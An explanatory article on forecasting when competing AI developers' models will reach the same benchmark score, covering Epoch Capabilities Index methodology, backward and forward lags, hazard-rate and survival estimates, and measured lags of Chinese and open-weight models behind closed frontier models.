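# Forecasting when competing AI models will reach the same benchmark score

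## Benchmark thresholds, lags and deadlines

Catch-up forecasts in artificial intelligence are estimates of when one developer's model will match a result that a rival's model has already reached. The result is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) or SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). A forecaster picks a score and gives either a date when the trailing model should reach it or a probability that it will do so before a deadline. Governments, security teams and AI companies use these forecasts to judge how long a technical lead will last.

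### A question and its parts

In 2026 Sentinel, a team that publishes probabilities for world events, estimated a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model would score 160 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by March 2027. The ECI is a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Sentinel treated 160 as the threshold for a "Fable-level" model, a term that refers to Anthropic's Claude Fable.

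It is enough for one Chinese AI company, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu, to reach the benchmark threshold. A benchmark threshold is a fixed score on a fixed test, in this case 160 on the ECI. The deadline is March 2027, which is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies whether March itself counts. Epoch AI computes the score, but whoever judges the question still needs instructions for awkward cases. For *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, the judge uses the latest official scores at the end of the year, even if Epoch AI has revised its method or its set of benchmarks. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the judge may adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.

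Changing any of these parts changes the question. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters expected an open-source model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to arrive on 15 December 2026, on average. A reader of Sentinel's blog wondered whether the 73% for March meant that the team had moved its estimate back. The team thought the two forecasts were consistent, and the reader then noticed that an average arrival date and a 73% chance of arrival by a deadline are answers to different questions. The April forecast was also about open-source models, while the 73% was for Chinese ones.

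Those two groups overlap a good deal. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI risk, most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, while the strongest American models are closed. A frontier model here means one that set a new record for capability when it came out. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months on the ECI.

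The crossing date is the date a developer first released a model that scored at or above the threshold. Release dates are convenient because they are public, but a company may have had the model in house for months before releasing it.

### How Epoch AI estimates the ECI

A single benchmark works badly as a ruler for a long race. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores bunch together at the top, and two developers may have no published results on the same test at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has one ability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

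score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how steeply the score rises with ability. For example, on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, a model with ability 1.5 would score 12% and a model with ability 2.5 would score 88%.

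Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because placing models on a common scale requires overlap between benchmarks. If models A and B share one test and B and C share another, the fit can compare A with C.

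The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if we add a constant to every ability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, OpenAI's o3 had 2.51 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the ECI, on which o3 scores about 147.

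Reducing a model to one number causes problems for anyone forecasting a threshold. Two models with the same ECI can have different strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the fit predicted, and Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A Chinese model could reach an ECI of 160 and still be worse than Fable at programming. Because Epoch AI fits all the results together, new ones can also change the scores of older models, so a model just under the threshold may cross it months after its release without having changed.

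The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this five-point interval equals more than four months of progress, about as long as the lag between open-weight and closed models.

### Backward and forward lag

Suppose a leader releases a model with an ECI of 160 today, and a follower releases one with an ECI of 153 the same day. The backward lag is the time since the leader first reached 153. The forward lag is the time from today until the follower reaches 160. An analyst can look up the backward lag but has to forecast the forward lag, which is the one a deadline question depends on.

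Draw each developer's progress as a straight line. If the gap is g points, the leader climbed those points at a rate r_L and the follower will climb them at a rate r_F, then the backward lag is g/r_L and the forward lag is g/r_F. The two are equal only when the rates are equal. With a gap of 7 points:

| Case | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both improve by 14 points a year | 6 months | 6 months |
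| Follower slows to 7 points a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| Follower speeds up to 21 points a year | 6 months | 4 months |
| Leader had 153 only two months ago, then jumped to 160; follower keeps to 14 points a year | 2 months | 6 months |

The last row is the most likely to mislead. When the leader's score jumps, the follower seems closer in time than it is, because the leader was at the follower's level so recently. A jump by the follower has the opposite effect and can close the gap immediately.

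A backward lag is a completed forward lag for an older, lower threshold. In the first row, the follower reached 153 six months after the leader did. Using those six months to forecast when the follower will reach 160 assumes that the lag is the same at both thresholds. 80,000 Hours made this assumption when it reported that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, then advised its audience to expect China to match the capabilities of the most powerful American AI about six months later. The assumption is a reasonable first guess when both lines are straight and parallel, but a poor one just after the leader has made an unusually large advance, unless the follower is about to make the same advance with the same lag.

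The forward lag can also depend on what the leader does next. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a follower that advances in two ways: by its own research, at speed a, and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. While the leader keeps moving and the gap stays constant, the follower's speed is a + δG. It reaches the leader's present level after G/(a + δG) months, which is also the backward lag. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to pick up as it approaches, and the wait becomes

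ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Gan took a backward lag of six months and a wait of twelve months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculated that borrowed knowledge would have to contribute about four times as much as the follower's own research to reconcile the two figures. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of how large the effect is.

### From a waiting time to a probability

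A lag is a length of time, and Sentinel's question needs a probability. The simplest bridge between them is the hazard rate: the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Let the hazard be a constant λ per month. The chance of passing through a short interval dt without a crossing is 1 − λdt, and multiplying these chances together over T months gives exp(−λT). The probability of a crossing by time T is whatever remains:

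P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT).

The chance that the follower is still short of the threshold shrinks by the same proportion every month. With λ = 0.10, the probability of a crossing is 26% after three months, 45% after six, 70% after twelve and 91% after twenty-four. The average wait is 1/λ, or ten months, but the probability passes 50% at about seven months and reaches 63% at ten. This is one reason why an average date is not a 50% deadline. The formula also shows how a forecast should change with its deadline. If Sentinel's 73% came from a constant hazard, the forecast should have been 48% for half the time and 93% for twice the time.

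The estimate of λ from past cases is the number of crossings divided by the total time that all the developers spent waiting. If three developers crossed after four, six and eight months and a fourth has still not crossed after twelve, the estimate is 3/30, or 0.10 a month. The fourth developer's lag is a censored observation, meaning that only its minimum is known. Leaving it out would raise the estimate to 3/18, or about 0.17 a month, and make rivals look much quicker than they are.

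A forecaster can add several developers' hazards to get the hazard that any one of them reaches the score, provided that their chances are independent. Chinese companies' chances are not independent, because the same chip shortage could hold all of them back. Sentinel wrote in its reply to the reader that Chinese models would reach the score if the trend lines continued, but that a lack of chips could stop the lines from rising.

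A constant hazard is a crude model of how a follower catches up. A follower on a steady trend six months behind has almost no chance of crossing the threshold next month, yet the formula with an average wait of six months gives 15%. A constant hazard is easier to defend when the forecaster knows roughly how long such waits last but little about where the follower now stands. Otherwise the hazard should start low and rise as the gap closes. The general formula adds up this changing hazard over time to a total H and gives P = 1 − exp(−H).

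Forecasters judge probabilities by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Sentinel's 73% forecast would score 0.07 if a Chinese model reaches the threshold by the deadline and 0.53 if none does. One result is almost no evidence of calibration, and ten questions that all depend on the same model release provide little more evidence than one.

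### Who uses these forecasts

For people who defend computer systems, the forward lag is the time they have to prepare. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic gave a strong version of Mythos Preview, a model that is especially good at developing software exploits, to the participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Their head start lasts until attackers have an equivalent model. An open-weight equivalent would be the hardest to control, because its developer cannot withdraw it or enforce safeguards on other people's machines. The website Citizen Hacker tracks a forward lag for this purpose called "Time-to-Parity", the number of days between the first frontier model to cross a given score on SWE-bench Verified and the first open-weight model to match it. However, the benchmark tests software repair, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to attack software.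 For defenders, the chance of a short lag also matters more than the average. With a constant hazard of 0.10 a month, the average wait is ten months, but a team that needs six months to patch its systems has a 45% chance of being too late.

The same forecasts bear on how fast American companies should develop AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting training, to give themselves time to make models safe and outside evaluators time to check them. He wrote that the US lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down, because if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, drew a harsher lesson from a lead of six to nine months: "every month counts". Zilan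 Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

Subtracting a slowdown from the current lead works only if the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that assumption, because a slower leader would leave its rivals less to copy. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from them. The longer figure is much less reliable because it is based on differences in computing power and on scarce evidence about how much copying helps. The article adds that Epoch AI's use of public release dates probably understates the American lead, by an estimated two months or so, because American companies often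 keep their strongest models in house.

Gan's model supports the idea that a follower would take longer than the raw lead to catch up with a halted leader, but that time shrinks as an agreed pause continues, because computing power keeps growing. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need twelve months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after a year and 5.7 months after two. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that months are the right unit and attributes the American advantage to having about nine times China's computing power. Whichever view is right, pacing depends on how long followers would take to catch up with a leader that has slowed down, and researchers have had to measure lags behind leaders that had not slowed down.

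## When each developer reached the level of GPT-5

GPT-5 makes a good test case because most of OpenAI's rivals have since caught up with it. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, and Epoch AI sets its ECI score at exactly 150, so anyone can look up how long each rival took to reach 150. A forecaster can use those forward lags as a starting point the next time a leader sets a new record score.

### The crossing dates

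In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, twelve developers besides OpenAI have a score for at least one model released after GPT-5. Nine of them had reached a score of 150 by that date.

| Developer | First model at 150 or more | Release date | ECI (90% interval) | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 (151.28–155.05) | 103 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 154.98 (153.30–156.55) | 182 |
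| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 152.09 (149.32–154.12) | 194 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.85 (149.28–151.98) | 243 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 152.56 (150.73–156.58) | 244 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.00 (149.37–152.57) | 256 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 (151.91–155.60) | 285 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 15 July 2026 | 150.17 (147.16–151.86) | 342 |
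| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July 2026 | 154.35 (152.20–156.05) | 358 |
| MiniMax | none (best: MiniMax-M3) | – | 147.76 (143.36–150.52) | over 390 |
| NVIDIA | none (best: Nemotron 3 Ultra) | – | 143.11 (141.10–144.82) | over 390 |
| Mistral | none (best: Mistral Medium 3.5) | – | 142.51 (139.71–145.30) | over 390 |

Google, Anthropic and xAI took between three and a half and six and a half months to reach GPT-5's level. That fits what Ho and colleagues concluded in 2025, that the leading companies were certainly within a year of each other and probably only a few months apart. At the time, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. Z.ai, the first Chinese developer to reach GPT-5's level, took eight months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by a similar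 amount since 2023, seven months on average.

The result depends on which developers are on the list. Amazon and Microsoft are excluded because their last scored models date from December 2024. Counting them as rivals would change the share that have reached GPT-5's level from nine of twelve to nine of fourteen. Thinking Machines is included, although it had no scored model until the day it reached that level. Other start-ups may have been working towards the same score without releasing a model, so they would not appear in the data. Including only the one that succeeded makes rivals look a little faster than they are.

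### Near misses and refits

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. Opus 4.5 scored 149.97, which is 0.03 points below GPT-5's level. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so this gap is less than a day of progress. But because of it, Anthropic's crossing date becomes the release date of its next model above that level, and its lag grows from 109 days to 182. The 90% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 148.00 to 152.68, so the probability that it really matched GPT-5 is close to 50%.

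That interval describes the right comparison because GPT-5 is one of the two fixed points of the scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Neither score has any uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. No model is fixed at a threshold of 160. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned the score of 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on an answer. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that Epoch AI now publishes a single value per model, based on its best score on each benchmark.

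Scores also change after release. Epoch AI has published several versions of the index, and the models nearest to 150 have moved back and forth across that score. The earliest fit in this comparison, an Epoch AI table that ends with a model from 17 December 2025, placed GPT-5.1 just above GPT-5, but both later fits place it just below.

| Model | Fit ending December 2025 | Fit of May 2026 | Fit of September 2026 |
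|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150.25 | 149.71 | 149.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.93 | 149.89 | 149.97 |
| GLM-5.1 | not yet released | 149.94 | 150.85 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | not yet released | 150.16 | 149.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | not yet released | 151.60 | 151.00 |
| Muse Spark | not yet released | 155.11 | 152.56 |

In Epoch AI's May data, Alibaba had reached GPT-5's level on 20 April with Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, and Z.ai had not yet reached it. By September, GLM-5.1 had gained 0.91 points, which gave Z.ai a date of 7 April, and the Qwen model had lost 0.83 points, which moved Alibaba's date to 19 May. The scores changed without any action by either company because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. The set of benchmarks also changes. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced thirteen additions in July, seven of which feed into the index.

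New models can also be missing from the data for a while. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026 but had no ECI score in the May data. Anyone who counted crossings at the end of May could not tell whether DeepSeek had just crossed. (It had not: the September score is 149.24.)

Dating the crossings by two other rules shows how much these doubts matter. A strict rule counts a model only if its whole 90% interval lies above 150. Under this rule, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep their dates, but xAI's lag grows from 194 days to 335, Z.ai's from 243 to 313 and Moonshot's from 256 to 343, while Thinking Machines has not crossed. A lenient rule counts any model whose interval reaches 150. Anthropic's lag then falls to 109 days and DeepSeek's to 260, and MiniMax crosses after 298. The lenient rule makes it easier for poorly measured models to qualify, because their intervals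 are wider. Alibaba's lag, for example, falls to an implausible 48 days because Qwen3-Max, with a score of 143.82, has an interval that extends to 157.77.

### From lags to a median and a range

We can turn the lags into a forecast by putting them in order and tracking the share of the twelve developers that have reached GPT-5's level. The share rises from zero to one twelfth on day 103, to two twelfths on day 182, and so on up to nine twelfths on day 358. The data end before MiniMax, NVIDIA and Mistral reach that level, so they are censored observations. They stay in the denominator throughout, which is why the share stops at 75%.

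The curve reaches one half, the median, on day 256, when Moonshot became the sixth of twelve developers to reach GPT-5's level. It reaches a quarter on day 194 and three quarters on day 358, so the middle half of the distribution runs from about six to twelve months. A 90% range has no upper end yet, because a quarter of the developers have not yet reached that level.

Leaving out the three censored developers would change the median only a little, to 244 days, but it would distort the slow end of the distribution. All nine remaining developers reached GPT-5's level within a year, so a forecaster who looked only at them would conclude that rivals always catch up that quickly.

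The median lag is uncertain because there are only twelve developers. If their lags were independent draws from one distribution, the interval from the third-shortest (194 days) to the tenth-shortest (unknown, but above 390 days) would have a 96% chance of containing the true median. Doubts about individual scores matter less, but the median is still 244 days under the lenient rule and 335 under the strict one. These two figures are extremes, because each rule settles every doubtful case in the same direction.

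The constant hazard rate from the previous section gives a second curve to compare with the first. The twelve developers waited a total of 3,377 days, and nine of them reached the level of GPT-5, which gives a rate of 0.081 crossings per developer per month. At that rate the median is 260 days, almost the same as the observed one, but the rest of the curve fits badly.

| Time since GPT-5 | Share of rivals that had crossed | Share under a constant hazard |
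|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 22% |
| 6 months | 17% | 39% |
| 9 months | 50% | 52% |
| 12 months | 75% | 62% |

Two of the twelve developers reached GPT-5's level in the first six months, and seven of the remaining ten did in the next six. The constant hazard gives a developer that hasn't yet reached that level about a 39% chance of doing so in either period. A forecaster who used it would have greatly overestimated the chance in the first six months and underestimated it in the next six.

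### Why scores move in steps

A developer's score on the ECI stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps, because it can change only when the developer releases a model (refits aside). A crossing therefore requires two things: a release, and a score on that release that clears the threshold. If r is the chance of one release during a period and q is the chance that the release clears the threshold, then

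P(crossing in the period) = r × q.

If a developer has a 60% chance of releasing a model in the next three months, and that model would have a 70% chance of reaching the target score, the developer has a 42% chance of reaching it in that time. If several releases are expected, the chance that at least one reaches the score is one minus the chance that all of them fall short.

The GPT-5 data provide estimates of both factors, how often rivals release models and how likely each release is to reach 150. The twelve rivals made 35 scored releases up to the point where they reached 150 or the data ended, and nine of those releases (26%) reached it. From August to December 2025, each rival that had not yet reached 150 released a model every 142 days on average, and one of 12 releases reached it. From January to August 2026, the average interval fell to 73 days, and eight of 23 releases reached 150.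 Releases became about twice as frequent and four times as likely to reach 150, which raised the hazard from 1.8% to 14.6% a month.

The count includes small, cheap models that their developers never meant to compete with GPT-5. Alibaba made eight of the 35 releases, and three of those eight were small or fast versions. The count also leaves out releases without enough benchmark results for a score. It is better to base a forecast on when the next model in each developer's main line is due.

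The method worked best for Moonshot. At the beginning of March 2026, its latest model was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January with a score of 148.22, which was 1.78 points below the threshold. Moonshot's last two releases had raised its score by 5.5 and 2.1 points, after gaps of 117 and 82 days. The same gaps would put the next release between 19 April and 24 May, with a good chance of reaching the threshold. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April and scored 151.00.

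Narrowly missing a score can delay a developer by months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, gained 2.8 points over its predecessor but fell 0.76 points short of 150. At the frontier's pace, 0.76 points is about twenty days of progress, but DeepSeek did not release another scored model for 98 days, so it reached 150 on 31 July. MiniMax released three scored models in the first half of 2026, at 146.78, 146.00 and 147.76, all below 150.

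A forecast made on 1 March 2026 would have predicted too few crossings. By then, eight rivals had a scored release after GPT-5, and three of them (Google, Anthropic and xAI) had crossed, meaning they had reached GPT-5's level. At that rate of three crossings in 1,509 days of waiting, each of the other five had a 31% chance of crossing by 1 September, for an expected total of between one and two. Four of the five crossed. At the same rate, the probability of four or more crossings was about 3% if the five were independent.

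Looking at how far each developer was from GPT-5's level would have improved the forecast. On the September scores, which differ slightly from those available in March, the five were between 1.8 and 3.8 points short. The frontier rises by 3.8 points in a little over three months, so a forecaster who expected the five to keep a similar pace would have given most of them much better than a 31% chance of reaching that level within six months. That forecaster would still have missed Meta, which had released no scored model since April 2025 and then reached the level in April 2026 with its next one.

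### The first rival, the k-th and all of them

When "rivals" will match a model can depend heavily on how many of them have to match it. The first of twelve rivals matched GPT-5 after 103 days and the sixth after 256, but after more than 390 days, at least one still has not. The first date is the one to use if the concern is a dangerous capability spreading at all, and a later date is needed to forecast when a capability will become common.

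Suppose each of three rivals has a 50% chance of crossing before a deadline. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. The chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. For n rivals with the same chance p, the chance that at least k of them cross is the binomial sum

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n,

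where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rivals out of n.

Now suppose the three rivals always succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds and the chance that all three succeed are then both 50%. Most real cases are somewhere between full independence and this extreme. For example, chips might be equally likely to be plentiful or scarce, and each rival might have an 80% chance of crossing the threshold if chips are plentiful and a 20% chance if they are scarce. Each rival's overall chance is still 50%.

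| Three rivals, 50% each | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Shared chip supply | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Perfect dependence | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Dependence lowers the probability that at least one rival crosses the threshold and raises the probability that all of them do. For example, if three rivals have chances of 70%, 40% and 10%, independence gives an 84% chance that at least one crosses and a 3% chance that all three do. Under the strongest possible dependence, a weaker rival succeeds only when every stronger one does, so the figures become 70% and 10%. A forecaster who is unsure about dependence can at least report both pairs.

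The constant hazard fails badly for the first rival. Twelve independent hazards of 0.081 a month add up to nearly one crossing a month, so the first should have come after about 31 days. It took 103 days, and the formula gives a wait at least that long a probability of less than 4%. Adding the hazards assumes that all twelve rivals could have crossed in August 2025, when most had no realistic chance of doing so.

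The time other record-setting models went unmatched is a better guide to when the first rival will match a leading model's score. Since September 2024, thirteen models have set a new record on the ECI at release. Other developers had matched twelve of those scores by September 2026, after 16, 23, 42, 47, 96, 103, 104, 112, 126, 130, 161 and 216 days. The thirteenth, set by Claude Fable 5, was still unmatched after 84 days, when the data ended.

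Fable 5's wait is censored at day 84, so the share of models still waiting can't be counted directly after that day. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate instead multiplies the shares of waits that continue past each crossing. Four waits had ended by day 47, which leaves nine of thirteen, or 69%. Fable 5 drops out of the count on day 84, leaving eight models. One of their waits ends on day 96, and the share still waiting falls to 69% × 7/8, or 61%. It falls to 52% on day 103 and 43% on day 104. The median wait for a first rival is therefore 104 days, so GPT-5's wait of 103 days was typical. The middle half of the distribution runs from 47 to 130 days.

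The thirteen waits provide less information than thirteen independent observations would, because some ended with the same release. Eight releases ended the twelve completed waits. Gemini 3 Pro alone ended four, because OpenAI had set four successive records that no other developer had matched. The longest wait, 216 days for OpenAI's o3, also nearly ended after 84 days, when Grok 4 scored 146.91 against o3's 147.06.

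These waits are longer than the figures usually given in news coverage. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on the ECI changed 17 times after February 2024, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. However, the new leader can come from the same company. GPT-5 lost the top position after 61 days to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, six weeks before any rival caught up. Seven weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a record lasts, but too short as a forecast of when a competitor will match it.

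### Why rivals' dates move together

Five developers released models scoring between 149.2 and 152.6 from 7 to 24 April 2026. Z.ai, Meta and Moonshot reached GPT-5's level, while Alibaba and DeepSeek just missed it. Chance could explain much of this clustering, so it is weaker evidence that rivals move together than it first appears. Eight developers reached the level between day 182 and the end of the data. If their dates had fallen at random over that period, three of them would have landed within thirteen days of each other, as these three did, about 40% of the time. The case that developers' dates are linked therefore has to rest mainly on known common causes.

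One of these is a new technique that every developer can adopt. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed in January and February 2025. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points in the 25 days between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The frontier had been rising by 6 points a year with the older kind of model and has risen by 14 a year with reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the old trend in the summer of 2024 would have underestimated the progress of almost every developer for the same reason, which is that the trend did not include reasoning models.

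The same events can also speed up or delay several followers at once. Several can learn from the same leading model, so one strong release can bring all their dates forward, while a chip shortage would delay all the Chinese developers. Four of the five Chinese developers in the table reached GPT-5's level within 115 days of each other, even though the first of them took 243 days. For a question about whether any Chinese model will reach a score by a given date, the five developers therefore amount to far fewer than five independent chances.

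Companies may also time their releases in response to each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and xAI released Grok 4.20 on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview also came out on the same day. These dates alone don't show whether any company reacted to another. If a company does release a finished model early because a rival is about to publish, it probably moves the release by days or weeks, which matters for a deadline next month but hardly at all for one next year.

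The index itself creates some dependence between models' scores. Because Epoch AI holds GPT-5 at 150, raising the estimate of GPT-5's ability lowers the scores of other models near that level. Between May and September 2026, Muse Spark lost 2.6 points, Grok 4.20 lost 2.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.0, although GLM-5.1 rose. A refit like that can move several rivals below a threshold at the same time.

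Claude and Gemini models have different strengths, so adding a programming benchmark could raise Anthropic's scores relative to Google's, and adding a benchmark with images could do the reverse.

A forecaster can take these causes into account without a precise correlation. As in the chip example above, they can choose a few states of the world that affect everyone, estimate each rival's chance within each state, and average the results, weighting each state by its likelihood. Those likelihoods are hard to judge, and nine crossings of one threshold provide little evidence about them.

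## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Many developers release open-weight models, so the group's lag behind closed models depends on whichever open model is ahead at the time. Researchers who measured this lag between October 2025 and December 2026 got figures from two to ten months because they used different tests and different rules for deciding when a model has caught up.

### Four months or six

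Epoch AI's four-month estimate is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the analysts took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

Epoch AI defines "significantly better" using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It randomly draws a new set of benchmark scores from the real ones, with some scores repeated and others left out, and refits the whole index. Repeating this many times gives each model many slightly different ECI scores. An open-weight model has plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repetitions.

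Epoch AI compares the two models within each repetition, which gives a very different answer from comparing their overall intervals. In the May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 (interval 148.4 to 159.3) and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (interval 155.4 to 165.8). Kimi K2.6 came out three days before GPT-5.5, so the overlap between their intervals could be misread as showing that it had no lag at all. Both intervals extend about 3 points below the score and nearly 8 points above it, which suggests that much of the error shifts the scores of all recent models in the same direction. This shared error cancels out when the models are compared within a single repetition.

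The 5% rule still favours the open model. If Epoch AI required the open model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag would be six months. That fits better with the average score gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. The stricter rule is also a better guide to forecasting questions that depend on official scores, because a model that falls a point short doesn't count, even if it might be as good.

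In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about three months (3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. The earlier estimate goes back to January 2023, so it includes seven weeks in the summer of 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also averages over scores instead of days. For each ECI score that both groups had reached, Epoch AI measured the time between the two groups reaching it. An average over days gives more weight to long periods in which no better open model appears.

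### One release, several lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler rule, counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from the Progress Index v1 of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response theory estimate, which infers each model's ability from its results on tests of different difficulty, much as the ECI does.

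Raschka chose it over the company's better-known Intelligence Index because the tests in that index change between versions. The Intelligence Index was at version 4.1 in June 2026 and 5.0.1 by early December. Comparing an old model's score on one version with a new model's score on another would confuse progress in the models with changes in the tests.

On the Progress Index, four open-weight models trailed closed ones by about two to just over four months when their weights came out: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. Amazon's Ergo trailed by 175 days, but it led only the American open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro already had a higher score when Ergo came out, 337 to 323, so Ergo's lag does not measure how long the first open model takes to match a closed one.

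*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study on the forum LessWrong by the team behind the programming benchmark WeirdML, measures the lag on individual benchmarks instead of an index. For most benchmarks, the team set score thresholds five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. About 110 of these measurements, from 17 benchmarks, gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

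The two methods agree about DeepSeek-R1. The LessWrong team's clocks ran from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to that of R1 on 20 January 2025, and the resulting 4.3 months match Raschka's 130 days. The methods can disagree when one open model passes several closed models at once, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 in June, 148 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's rule gives a lag of 64 days. If no other open model had already passed 323, clocks at the two scores would give an average of 106 days.

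Raschka's figure measures how far behind the new model is, while the clocks measure how long the closed models' leads lasted. A commenter on the LessWrong study objected to a data point that seemed to put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind. The team replied that the model was less than ten months behind, but that the gap it closed had lasted about ten months. The clocks are more useful for predicting how long a new lead will last.

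The lag also depends on the day it is measured, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a new leading open model came out every three months, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag across all days would be about 110 days. This is one reason Epoch AI's averages are longer than most of Raschka's lags.

A model's weights can also come out later than the model itself. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's lag was 84 days at release, which is the figure that suits a question about Chinese models. If Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the lag for a question about open-weight models was 95 days.

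### Public and private tests

The LessWrong team found that open-weight models trail closed ones by almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can train a model on very similar tasks. Private benchmarks hide their questions, which makes both harder. The team suspects that developers of open models filter their training data less carefully, train more towards the tests, or both.

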